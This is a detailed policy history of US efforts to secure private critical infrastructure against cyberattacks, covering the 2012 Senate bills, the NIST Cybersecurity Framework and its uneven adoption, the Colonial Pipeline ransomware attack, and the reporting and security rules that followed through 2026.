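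| Function | What a company does |
|---|---|
| Identify | Find out which computers, data and services it depends on, and what threatens them |
| Protect | Control access, train staff, maintain equipment and keep backups |
| Detect | Monitor its systems for signs of an attack |
| Respond | Contain the attack, investigate it and tell the people who need to know |
| Recover | Restore normal service and learn from what went wrong |

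The 2014 version divides these functions into 22 categories, and those categories into 98 specific results. Beside each result, NIST listed sections of existing standards that explain how to achieve it. One result under Protect, for example, is that the company preserves the integrity of its network, separating parts of it "where appropriate".

Those two words mark the difference from the February bill's performance requirements. Under the NIST Framework, the company decides whether separation is appropriate.

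The **tiers** describe how systematically a company manages cyber risk. At Tier 1, Partial, it deals with problems as they come up. At Tier 2, Risk Informed, its managers have approved practices for handling risk, but the company may not apply them everywhere. At Tier 3, Repeatable, it has formal policies that it follows throughout and updates regularly. At Tier 4, Adaptive, it also keeps changing its defenses in response to new threats and its own experience.

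NIST encouraged companies at Tier 1 to consider moving up, but otherwise recommended a higher tier only where this would reduce risk at a reasonable cost. It did not intend the tiers as grades, and a small company with simple systems might sensibly stay at Tier 2.

A **profile** is a company's selection from the core. The company writes a current profile, which records the results it already achieves, and a target profile, which records the ones it wants. It compares the two, decides which gaps matter most, and plans how to close them. E&E News' *TSA to expand gas pipeline cybersecurity oversight* described how a pipeline operator might draft a profile of its defenses under the five functions.

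Nobody has to approve the target. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, pointed out in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) that NIST's frameworks leave each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable. This makes the NIST Framework useful to almost any company, but it also means two companies can use it properly and end up with very different levels of security.

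The Framework's main benefit was a common language for discussing security. An engineer who wanted a larger budget could show executives the gap between the company's current and target profiles, and a company could ask a supplier about its defenses in terms both understood. Roger Thornton, the chief technology officer of the security company AlienVault, told the Los Angeles Times that the document was much better than he had expected. He had a commercial interest in it, because he expected it to help him explain his products to customers.

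Phil Lieberman, a software executive who shared the senator's surname, told the same newspaper that the NIST Framework would not force companies that were naive or "just cheap" to invest properly. He was right, although a naive company might learn from writing a profile that it had underestimated its risk.

The newspaper reported that the government also had no formal system for tracking how companies used the NIST Framework or whether it worked. The annual reports under section 8 covered only the listed owners and measured whether they took part in the department's program, not whether their security improved.

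### Three designs for one pipeline

The order borrowed several ideas from the bills, but without Congress it could neither compel owners nor offer them legal protection:

| | February bill | July bill | 2013 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Systems the Department of Homeland Security designates as covered critical infrastructure | Owners of what a federal council identifies as critical cyber infrastructure | Any owner that chooses to use the NIST Framework; the department separately lists infrastructure at greatest risk |
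| Who writes the standard | The department, using industry proposals if they are adequate | Industry groups propose; the council approves, amends or adds | NIST, working with industry |
| Whether compliance is required | Yes, with civil penalties | No, unless a regulator uses existing powers to require it | No, unless a regulator uses existing powers to require it |
| Who checks | The owner certifies itself or hires an assessor; the department enforces | The owner certifies itself or hires an assessor; the council may inspect certified owners | Nobody, unless a regulator requires it |
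| What a firm gains | No punitive damages if it complies | No punitive damages if certified; faster clearances, technical help and threat warnings | Threat warnings, technical help and faster clearances; no protection from lawsuits |
| Effect on state law | Overrides comparable state security rules | Almost none | None |

Imagine a company whose pipeline carries most of a region's gasoline and jet fuel. Its offices and control room share a network, so an intruder who got into the company's email could reach the pumps. Suppose that, as with the power company, separating the office and control-room networks would cost $4 million a year and save the company only $1 million.

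Under the February bill, the Department of Homeland Security could have designated the pipeline's control system, on the ground that an attack could cause catastrophic economic damage by disrupting fuel supplies for a long time. It could then have required the company to prevent an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps.

Separation would still have cost the company $3 million a year more than it saved. The company would therefore have decided differently if it had expected to lose more than that each year in penalties for refusing.

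The February bill had two weaknesses in this case. The department would have designated particular systems, and it might have overlooked an office computer, such as one used for billing, that the company needed to sell fuel. Enforcement might also have been slow. If Congress had passed the bill in 2012 and industry had resisted, Stewart Baker's estimate of eight to ten years would have put enforcement between 2020 and 2022.

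Under the July bill, the National Cybersecurity Council could have adopted the same goal as a voluntary practice. The company would then have compared the $3 million shortfall with the benefits of certification and probably decided not to take part. It would still have had to report significant cyber incidents.

Section 103(g) would then have applied. TSA believed that it could regulate cybersecurity in transportation, so it could probably have made the practice mandatory for pipelines without a new law. The Chamber's "short hop" was therefore legally possible for this company. But in 2014 TSA had the same power and a new set of federal guidelines, and it chose to keep encouraging companies, so it would probably have sent Congress an explanation instead of writing a rule.

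Under the 2013 order, the government might have told the company in a confidential letter that its pipeline was on the section 9 list. The company could have applied for faster clearances for its security staff, signed up for threat warnings, and used the NIST Framework to write a current profile, which would have recorded that the office and control networks were connected.

The company would then have had to decide whether to put separation in its target profile. If its managers counted only the company's own losses, they would have compared $4 million with $1 million and left it out. The company could still have truthfully told customers that it used the NIST Framework.

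The exercise might have changed their minds if it had shown that the shared network made an attack much more likely than they had thought. Separation might then have saved the company enough to pay for itself.

Fear of lawsuits might also have persuaded companies to follow the NIST Framework. The Congressional Research Service agreed with Lieberman that people suing a company after an attack could use the government's recommendations against it. It is hard to say how strong a reason this was, since the Framework would not have bound courts and a company could argue that its own target profile was reasonable. If the company lost, the order did not protect it from punitive damages, even if it had done everything NIST suggested.

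### What Congress then passed

In July 2013 Jay Rockefeller, who had cosponsored both 2012 bills, introduced a much narrower one with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. Their bill, S. 1353, authorized NIST to keep working with industry on voluntary guidelines, and supported cybersecurity research, education and public awareness. It had no designations, no federal council to approve the guidelines, and no certificates.

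The Chamber supported the bill. In a letter to the two senators, its chief lobbyist called the bill "narrowly tailored" and thanked them for its "nonregulatory provisions" and for taking it through the normal committee process, which opponents had complained was missing in 2012 (Josten 2013). The letter suggests that the Chamber could accept voluntary guidelines if no federal official decided what counted as adequate security.

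Josten also welcomed that S. 1353 did not write parts of the administration's framework process into law, because he wanted to see how that process worked first. He repeated the Chamber's request for an information-sharing law with liability protection.

S. 1353 became the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014. The House and Senate passed it late on December 11, and Obama signed it a week later. The law firm Hunton & Williams told clients in *Congress Takes Action on Stalled Cybersecurity Legislation* (2014) that the act essentially codified the process NIST had already used. By then the NIST Framework had been out for ten months. The law gave no agency new regulatory authority, but it made supporting voluntary, industry-led standards a continuing part of NIST's job, so a later president could not end that work just by revoking the executive order.

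A less noticed provision of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 113–274* (2014) called for a study of how far each infrastructure sector had adopted the voluntary standards, why sectors had or had not done so, and how successful the standards had been. The 2013 order had not required anyone to answer these questions for infrastructure as a whole.

Congress passed several other cybersecurity bills that week, largely without debate. One gave a firmer legal basis to the Department of Homeland Security's center for exchanging threat information with companies. But none included the liability protection businesses wanted, and Hunton & Williams predicted that worries about lawsuits would continue to limit sharing.

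In February 2015, Obama issued another executive order, *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Federal Register, 2015). It encouraged companies to form organizations for exchanging threat information and made it easier for those organizations to work with the government. Like the 2013 order, it could not protect companies from lawsuits.

Congress finally did so at the end of that year. Dianne Feinstein had introduced an information-sharing bill in July 2014, and Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, brought it back in March 2015 after the Senate Intelligence Committee approved it by 14 votes to 1. In June, Mitch McConnell, now the majority leader, tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. He got 56 of the 60 votes he needed, with 40 against, and this time the opposition was mainly Democrats. The Senate passed the bill separately in October. Congress then put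 the final text into a large spending bill, which Obama signed on December 18, 2015.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor and defend their own networks, and share technical information about threats with each other and the government. It protects them from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Privacy groups thought this safeguard was too weak, and Ron Wyden, who had voted against the 2012 bill, opposed this one too. Sharing is voluntary, and the law sets no security standards for private infrastructure.

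Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse that day. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026.

The 2015 law gave companies liability protection for sharing threat information without requiring them to accept security standards in return. But it did not protect a pipeline company, for example, from customers who sued it over poor security, so Congress could still offer that protection in exchange for standards.

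## 2014 to 2021: what voluntary adoption achieved

### How many organizations used the Framework

By October 2021 people had downloaded the NIST Framework about 1.6 million times, according to figures NIST gave GAO. Downloading it doesn't commit anyone to using it, so surveys are better evidence of adoption, though most were small or had a commercial sponsor.

Dimensional Research, a market research firm, ran a survey in 2016 for Tenable, which sells security software. It questioned 338 IT and security professionals in the United States, according to SC Magazine. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* reported that 29 percent of organizations used the Framework. The share was 37 percent among organizations with at least 5,000 employees and 17 percent among those with 100 to 1,000.

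The research firm Gartner had estimated the Framework's adoption at 30 percent for 2015, in a report that Tenable quoted when announcing a product. Gartner also forecast that more than half of US enterprises would use the Framework by 2020. A later survey of 324 security decision makers, summarized in Tenable's *Trends in Cybersecurity Frameworks and Foundational Controls*, suggested that adoption of security frameworks in general had stalled, with only NIST's gaining users.

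A company's statement that it used the Framework is weak evidence of how much it did. In the 2016 survey, 64 percent of users applied some of the recommended controls but not all. Since only 29 percent of organizations used the Framework, at most about one in ten applied every control. Partial use was not necessarily a failure, because NIST wanted each company to choose the results it needed.

Cost was one obstacle. At least half of the respondents thought adoption required a high level of investment, according to ExecutiveGov. Organizations that had adopted the Framework only in part also cited the lack of a regulatory requirement, roughly as supporters of mandates would have predicted.

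Federal agencies later ran surveys of their own:

| Who asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS), late 2019 | 100 small and midsize information technology businesses | 63 used the Framework, alone or with other guidance |
| Department of Energy, by 2021 | Security specialists at energy companies; the poll went to 145 people at 77 companies | 71 percent used the Framework, most of them alongside the department's own self-assessment tool |
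| Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security, 2021 | 857 respondents in transportation | The agencies had not finished the analysis by November 2021 |
| Department of Agriculture, for its 2020 report | About 350 representatives received the questions | Too few replied for the answers to be useful |

These percentages are higher than Tenable's, but they don't show that adoption grew from 29 percent to 63 or 71. The agencies surveyed different industries, and people who use a government framework are probably more willing to answer a government survey about it. The businesses in the 2019 survey said they belonged to one or more of eight sectors. Each sector contains thousands of companies, but none had more than 40 respondents.

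Somewhat under a third of US organizations probably used the Framework in some form by 2016. More probably did by 2021, but nobody knows how many more.

### What the responsible agencies measured

Congress had directed GAO, in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, to study adoption sector by sector. GAO repeatedly found that the agencies responsible for the sectors did not have adoption figures.

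GAO concluded in its first review, in December 2015, that DHS could not tell whether its efforts to promote the Framework were working. GAO found that none of the nine lead agencies had measured use of the Framework in its sectors by February 2018, and that two of the nine had a method for doing so two years later. In February 2022, GAO found that agencies had determined how widely the Framework had been adopted in three of the 16 sectors that federal policy by then recognized, had taken first steps in four, and had done nothing in the other nine.

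Even "three of 16" flatters the voluntary system. The three sectors were the defense industry, government facilities, and water:

- In defense, the figure was that about 95 percent of contracts contained a clause requiring certain NIST security measures. Those companies were under a contractual duty, so this was not voluntary adoption. A clause is also not proof of compliance, and the Defense Department's inspector general had found in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether contractors carried out the requirements.
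- Government facilities meant federal agencies, which a president had ordered to use the Framework.
- In water, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 146 of 264 utilities eligible for its free assessments had adopted the Framework. This was voluntary, but most of the water sector is in public hands.

So almost eight years after NIST published the Framework, the government had no sector-wide figure for voluntary adoption in any mainly private industry.

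The agencies' usual explanation was that companies did not have to answer surveys. Treasury officials said they had no authority to compel replies from financial firms, and that surveying all 800,000 organizations in the sector would be difficult. The lack of authority is a much stronger reason than the size of the sector. A random sample of a few thousand would have been enough, but it would have been of little use if the careless firms didn't reply.

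Measuring adoption and its results remained difficult after 2021. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture concluded that the extent of adoption in the food industry was "unknown", partly because companies were unwilling to share the information. GAO nevertheless credited the department with learning about the limits of its data. As of February 2026, Treasury had not identified any steps it had taken with the financial industry toward measuring improvements, according to GAO. GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* added that the sector's cybersecurity plan was out of date and had no way to measure progress.

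### Whether security improved

A company can use the Framework without becoming more secure, for instance by writing a profile and never acting on it. There is less evidence on whether the Framework improved security than on whether companies used it.

For its 2020 review, GAO interviewed 12 organizations in six high-risk sectors. All 12 used the Framework at least partly, and they reported varying benefits, such as identifying risks better. This result doesn't measure adoption, because GAO selected the 12 from lists of known users that it had requested from industry groups. The reported benefits are slightly more informative, but they are still the opinions of organizations that had chosen to use the Framework.

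The best data on adoption come from the water sector. The 146 utilities in EPA's program reported at their first assessment that they carried out 38 percent of the activities EPA had derived from the Framework. After two follow-up assessments, they reported 50 percent. GAO described this gain of 12 percentage points as an increase of about 32 percent, which is correct relative to the starting level.

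The cause of the gain is also unclear. EPA's program gave each utility an outside assessment and an action plan, and a utility that asks for such help already wants to improve. The same help based on a different checklist might have worked just as well.

Of the 57 people in the energy sector who answered questions about the Framework's effects, 12 reported better basic security practices, 11 better risk management and 7 better responses to incidents. Energy officials told GAO that if a company buys a security tool because of the Framework and the tool stops an attack, the company cannot tell whether to credit the tool or the Framework.

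Later figures have similar weaknesses. The Defense Department reported that companies that had gone through its assessment more than once improved their security practices by an average of 42 percent. DHS found that organizations enrolled in its free scanning service had fewer known, actively exploited flaws on their networks in June 2023 than in April 2022. The scanning result measures actual security more directly than a count of practices does. But these organizations were receiving regular reports of their own flaws, so they were likely to fix at least some of them.

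This evidence is consistent with the Framework doing some good for organizations that took it seriously, but it does not show that successful attacks became rarer or less harmful.

### Whether the most dangerous firms took part

The case for regulation in 2012 was mainly about companies whose failure would hurt other people. If 90 percent of firms adopted the Framework but the other 10 percent ran the largest pipelines and power plants, the public would still be exposed to much of that harm.

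Section 9 of the 2013 order required DHS to list the most critical companies, and DHS was still updating that list every year in 2018, according to its *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* (2018). Agencies had to report to the president each year on those companies' participation, but the adoption figures that GAO collected cover whole sectors or survey respondents and do not separate the listed companies from the rest.

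In Tenable's survey, large organizations were about twice as likely as small ones to use the Framework. But size is a poor guide to how much danger an organization's failure would pose. A week-long computer outage at a water utility with 50 employees would endanger many more people than one at a retailer with 50,000.

In July 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that DHS had been unable to provide reliable data on whether its partnership programs led companies to invest efficiently in "national level (as opposed to enterprise level) resilience". The voluntary approach most needed to close the gap between those two levels. The power company in the earlier example turned down protection that cost $4 million a year because it would save the company only $1 million, even though it would save customers another $9 million. The Framework might have helped the company's managers find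 cheaper protection, but it gave them no new reason to take the customers' savings into account.

### How the Framework gained force without a new mandate

The Framework did become compulsory for some organizations, beginning with federal agencies. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu 2026), a Federation of American Scientists article, traces the process to 2016. Federal law already required inspectors general to audit their agencies' security every year, and in 2016 officials reorganized the audit measures around the Framework's five functions. Agencies were therefore graded on those functions before anyone had ordered them to use the Framework.

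On May 11, 2017, President Donald Trump issued *Executive Order 13800*, which directed that each agency head "shall use" the Framework. It gave agencies 90 days to report on the risks they had accepted and how they would put the Framework into practice. Tom Bossert, Trump's homeland security adviser, said agencies would now "practice what we preach", according to MeriTalk.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a schedule for this in memo M-17-25. Agencies had to name a responsible senior official by May 26 and submit their security data and an action plan by July 14. OMB would then rate each agency as high risk, at risk or managing risk, and a senior official had to sign a reply by August 9. OMB had also aligned its technology budget guidance with the Framework. Liu argues that the budget was what really put pressure on agencies, because an agency that ignored the Framework risked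 having OMB question or cut its request.

In the first ratings, OMB and DHS put 71 of 96 agencies in the two worse categories (OMB, *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan*, 2018). In fiscal year 2016, agencies could not identify the method of attack in 38 percent of the incidents that had compromised their information or systems. These results are weak evidence about the 2017 order's effect, because the data came largely from before the order or from its first weeks. They count more against mandates in general, since federal agencies had been under legal security duties for years.

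The 2017 order was much less demanding for private infrastructure. It directed officials to work out how they could support the companies on the section 9 list and to ask those companies what would help, but it placed no duty on the companies.

Defense contracts required companies handling certain sensitive information to follow a separate NIST document, SP 800-171, whose requirements the Defense Department had matched to the Framework's functions. Liu believes that government use, spreading through contracts, made the Framework the private sector's default. This may be partly true, but the estimates of 29 and 30 percent date from before the 2017 order, so many companies had adopted the Framework before federal agencies were required to use it.

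The Federal Trade Commission added some pressure through enforcement. According to the NTIA, the commission has brought dozens of data security and privacy cases, including some against companies that promised reasonable or industry-standard protection and did not provide it. A company that falsely advertised its use of the Framework therefore risked enforcement. But a company that set itself a low target, met it and described this honestly gave the commission no broken promise to punish.

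State legislatures offered companies an incentive that Obama could not. Ohio, Utah, Iowa and other states passed laws giving organizations an affirmative defense against data breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized standard such as the Framework. A company that proves it met this condition can defeat the claim. These laws are more generous than the 2012 bills, which would have protected compliant owners only from punitive damages.

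The state laws give a retailer or a hospital holding thousands of personal records a good reason to adopt the Framework, because doing so provides a defense against lawsuits over stolen data. That defense is worth little to a power company, whose main danger to the public is a blackout and whose customers would sue over spoiled food and idle factories. The strongest new incentive was therefore best suited to data breaches, while the Senate had debated attacks on critical infrastructure in 2012.

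### Why insurers put little pressure on companies

Many officials hoped that insurers would get companies to improve their cybersecurity, which Congress had not done. In October 2012, between the two Senate votes, DHS met with experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that officials expected insurers to learn from past claims which protections worked and to offer discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to write.

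The market grew, but insurers never learned to do this well. Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, give several reasons.

Insurers had little data because companies kept many incidents secret, and that data went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and premiums rose sharply. Insurers also found it hard to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied mainly on questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

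Most insurers therefore set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same premium as before. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and still did not develop the means to verify customers' security.

Insurers also feared that a single attack could hit thousands of customers at once through a shared operating system or cloud provider. Many responded by limiting how much coverage they sold and excluding some of the worst risks, including state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers that would not pay for an attack on a power grid had no financial reason to care how well the grid was protected.

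However, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it. If insurers did spread even one effective protection across many companies, that was a real achievement, perhaps larger than any GAO could attribute to the Framework.

But better insurers would not have solved the power company's problem. The $4 million protection cuts the company's own expected losses by $1 million a year, so even an insurer with perfect information could lower the premium by only about that much. The company would still be $3 million short. The insurer would take the customers' $900 million into account only if the customers could sue for it and the policy covered those lawsuits.

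### Voluntary or mandatory

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only regulation in advance is likely to change companies' behavior much. Their history of insurance is convincing, but the failure of insurance does not prove that regulation would have succeeded. They accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers, including poor data and systems that are hard to assess, and will get some things wrong. They recommend first requiring companies to report incidents and carry out audits and tests, which would at least produce the information that insurers and GAO lacked.

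Liu is more favorable to voluntary standards, at least as a beginning, because officials can write them quickly and companies that help write them have less reason to fight them. NIST, for example, finished the Framework in a year, after Congress had spent several years failing to pass a bill. But Liu concedes that the Framework remains voluntary for private infrastructure as a whole and became binding mainly where the government was the employer or the customer.

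Evidence about industry supports both sides of the debate over mandates. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms concentrate on what regulators require and were unlikely to adopt the Framework unless regulators demanded it, which is good evidence that mandates change what companies do. But officials from eight of the industry coordinating councils said that existing regulatory and industry requirements could hinder adoption of the Framework, which is close to the Chamber's earlier warning that compliance would crowd out security.

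The data cannot show whether the Framework reduced losses, because no similar country or industry went without it. NIST published it for everyone on the same day, and foreign governments adopted it too. Industries with binding rules, such as nuclear power, are a poor comparison because they differ from the others in their technology, their money and the attackers they attract. Counting attacks before and after 2014 would not settle the question either. If attackers became more numerous and more skilled, losses could have risen even while the Framework was preventing many of them.

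EPA could have run a small experiment by randomly dividing the 264 eligible utilities into two groups, offering its assessments to one group first, and testing the security of both before offering them to the second. This would have measured the combined effect of the Framework and EPA's help. Nobody learned that much about any sector during these seven years.

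## 2021 to 2026: mandates after the Colonial Pipeline attack

### How one password stopped a pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel across the Southern and Eastern United States. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), its chief executive said the company had about 950 employees and ran the country's largest pipeline for refined products. On May 7, 2021, the company found a ransom note on its computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked the company's files and wanted money to unlock them. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and shut down its 5,500 miles of pipeline for most of a week. The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, said 16,000 filling stations went without deliveries.

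Blount told senators that the attackers had used a single stolen password, according to Insurance Journal's *Hackers Only Needed a Single Password to Disrupt Colonial Pipeline, CEO Testifies* (2021). The password opened an old virtual private network (VPN), a service that lets staff connect to the company's network remotely. The VPN did not require a second proof of identity. An employee had apparently used the same username and password on another website, and the company thought the VPN was no longer in use, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*.

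The ransomware hit the accounting system and other office computers, and Colonial itself shut down the pipeline. Blount said the company did so to keep the ransomware from spreading to the control systems, while press reports suggested that the company also had trouble working out what to bill its customers.

### What TSA required before and after

Before the attack, TSA, the agency responsible for pipeline security, had published only voluntary guidelines. It did not track who followed them, according to a June 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service. TSA had also offered Colonial a voluntary review of its networks, but the company put it off, citing the pandemic and a move to a new headquarters.

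Four days after the attack, Richard Glick, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said that either TSA should adopt mandatory standards or Congress should close the gap, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. TSA acted first, ordering the operators of critical pipelines in late May to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and assess their weaknesses. A second directive in July required specific defenses.

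TSA could move this fast because a 2001 law lets it issue emergency security directives without asking for public comment. A board of senior officials must approve any directive that lasts more than 90 days. TSA has since renewed and revised its directives many times and extended them to railroads. GAO counts five directives and the Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty, probably because the latter counts revisions separately.

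TSA had told the White House in 2014 that it had the power to regulate, but it became willing to use that power only in 2021. Section 103(g) of the July 2012 bill, which would have pressed regulators to make voluntary practices mandatory, might have led TSA to act sooner, but TSA could regulate without it.

Tom Ridge warned in 2012 that a light touch would turn into a stranglehold, but TSA's directives moved in the opposite direction. The early rules were prescriptive, and pipeline companies complained that some of them did not suit their equipment. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the rules to set results and leave more of the method to the operator. The first rules, written in a hurry after the attack, were harder on industry than the performance requirements that the Chamber had fought in 2012.

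### Would the 2012 bill have prevented the attack?

Joseph Lieberman, by then out of the Senate, still regretted the bill's defeat. He told Bloomberg that when he and his colleagues had asked who was behind the opposition, "the answer we were getting was the energy companies and the pipeline companies" (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Every major US oil company had lobbied on the legislation. Colonial had not, but it belonged to groups that had, including the Chamber and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines.

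Collins told the Senate in 2021 that the country would have been much better prepared if her 2012 bill had passed, and that better information sharing would probably have reduced the impact of cyberattacks. This is more modest, and easier to defend, than claiming the bill would have prevented attacks.

The attackers got in through a VPN that led into Colonial's office network. Under the February bill, the Department of Homeland Security could have required a second proof of identity for remote connections, but only to systems it had designated. At Colonial, it would most likely have designated the pipeline's controls, not the office network. A broader rule might have failed too, because the bill let owners certify their own compliance. Colonial thought the VPN was out of use, so it could have certified in good faith that all its remote connections were protected. An outside tester might have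 found the VPN, but the bill did not require outside testing.

The February bill had a better chance of preventing the shutdown. If Colonial had been required to stop an intruder in its office network from reaching the pumps, its managers might have been confident enough to keep the fuel moving. Separating the two systems would not have helped with billing, but the bill also required plans for staying in operation, and a good plan would have included a way to record deliveries by hand.

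All this assumes that the rules were in force by May 2021, which Stewart Baker's estimate of the delay leaves in doubt.

Under the July bill, Colonial could have ignored all of these measures unless TSA had made them mandatory, which it had shown no wish to do. The bill would have required Colonial to report the attack, but the company called the FBI that day anyway.

Neither version of the 2012 bill would clearly have prevented the Colonial Pipeline attack. The February bill might have limited the damage to an expensive problem with office computers and avoided the week of fuel shortages. The July bill, the one the Senate voted on, would probably have changed little.

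### The incident-reporting law

Congress itself responded by reviving the duty to report incidents, the firmest obligation in the July 2012 bill. In July 2021 the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) said that no federal law required individual companies to disclose breaches. This was true of companies in general, though electricity firms already had to report some incidents and TSA had just imposed the same duty on pipelines.

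Warner's bill would have made federal agencies, their contractors and infrastructure operators report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that helps companies defend against cyberattacks. Collins supported it. Nearly all Republicans had voted against ending debate on the 2012 bill, but the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2021) described support for mandatory reporting as bipartisan.

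Even so, the legislation took another nine months. Four senators, two from each party, offered a version of the reporting bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters, Portman, Warner & Collins Introduce Amendment to Annual Defense Bill*. Congress left the amendment out of the final text. The Senate then passed a reporting bill unanimously on March 1, 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Congress put the reporting provisions into a large spending law that President Biden signed that month.

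The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no security standards, so a company that leaves an old VPN open doesn't violate CIRCIA as long as it reports any serious incident or ransom payment that results.

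It also left the details to CISA. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, nobody has to report under the act until a final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organizations in all 16 sectors. Industry groups and some members of Congress thought this was far too many. They also complained that too few companies would qualify for the exemption for those already reporting to another regulator.

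CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, after a lapse in the department's funding had delayed meetings with industry (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, companies still had no duty to report under it, although TSA's directives already required pipeline and rail operators to report incidents.

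### The list that Congress would not write

Reformers also wanted security requirements, which were harder to achieve than reporting rules. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to rethink cyber defense, recommended a law to identify "systemically important critical infrastructure", whose owners would get extra government help and accept extra security duties. This resembled the 2012 bill's plan to identify the few systems whose failure would cause widespread harm.

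John Katko, a New York Republican, introduced a House bill in 2021 to have CISA make the designations. The following year Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who had served on the commission, got the House to add a stronger version to its defense bill. It would have required designated organizations to give the government information about their security and suppliers. Banks and other business groups objected that it would duplicate rules they already followed and add burdens without clear benefits. Congress left the provision out of the final defense bill in December 2022.

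The objection that the proposal would duplicate existing regulation was reasonable for banks, which already had many regulators, but much weaker for companies that had none. Because the proposal covered both, its best-organized opponents were the companies with the least to gain from it.

The executive branch acted without a statute, as it had in 2013. The Department of Homeland Security already kept a confidential list under section 9 of Obama's 2013 order, and in April 2024 Biden directed it to keep a list of systemically important entities. Companies placed on that list had no new duty to improve their security.

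### The 2023 strategy and the water memo

Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published on March 2, 2023, concluded that the voluntary approach the federal government had followed since 1998 had brought meaningful improvements, but that without mandatory requirements the results had been inadequate and inconsistent. It added that the market often put companies that invested in security at a disadvantage. The sponsors of the 2012 bill had made the same argument, and the strategy offered little new data to support it.

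The administration planned to set minimum requirements using agencies' existing powers, and to ask Congress for more where those were insufficient. It also wanted software makers to bear more liability for insecure products. This went further than the 2012 bills, which had an exemption for commercial technology. Congress did not pass such a liability law.

The first test came the next day, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the states a memo about sanitary surveys, the inspections that states carry out at public water systems every few years. Inspectors had long looked at a system's equipment and operation. The EPA now interpreted "equipment" and "operation" to include the security of the computers that run the pumps and treatment, and told states to make utilities fix serious weaknesses.

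Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memo in a federal appeals court, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new regulation without the public comment period the law requires, and that Congress had already dealt with water cybersecurity by having larger utilities assess themselves. Another objection was practical: state inspectors who know about tanks and chlorine may know little about computer networks.

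The court suspended the memo in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The judges never decided whether the EPA's interpretation was right. It was plausible, since a computer that controls a pump is equipment, but the agency had chosen a weak procedure for a large change. About a month later, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Many controllers of that type still had the manufacturer's default password, which an inspector with little cybersecurity expertise could have checked for.

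### Binding rules in 2026

The Coast Guard has made more progress than the EPA. In 2014 it doubted that it could regulate cybersecurity as such, but in 2018 Congress amended the maritime security law to cover cyber risks. The Coast Guard published a final rule in January 2025. Ships and ports have had to report incidents since July 2025, and by July 2027 each must appoint a cybersecurity officer and submit a security plan for approval.

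TSA wants to replace its emergency directives with an ordinary regulation. The rule it proposed in November 2024 would cover about 293 operators, 115 of them in pipelines (TSA, 2024). Most operators would need TSA's approval for a security program, and each year they would have to compare their defenses with a target profile based on the NIST Framework, under which companies could choose their level of security without anyone's approval. The Chamber predicted this "short hop" from voluntary to mandatory in 2012. TSA proposed the rule more than ten years later, after the fuel shortage, and had still not completed it by June 2026.

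The official cost estimates help explain why Congress found reporting easier to pass than standards, since companies may fight harder against a rule that costs them more. CIRCIA's reporting requirements would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each organization covered. TSA's rule, which includes security programs, would cost $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $730,000 a year for each operator. These are averages, and costs would vary widely. For example, the 71 bus companies under TSA's rule would only have to report incidents.

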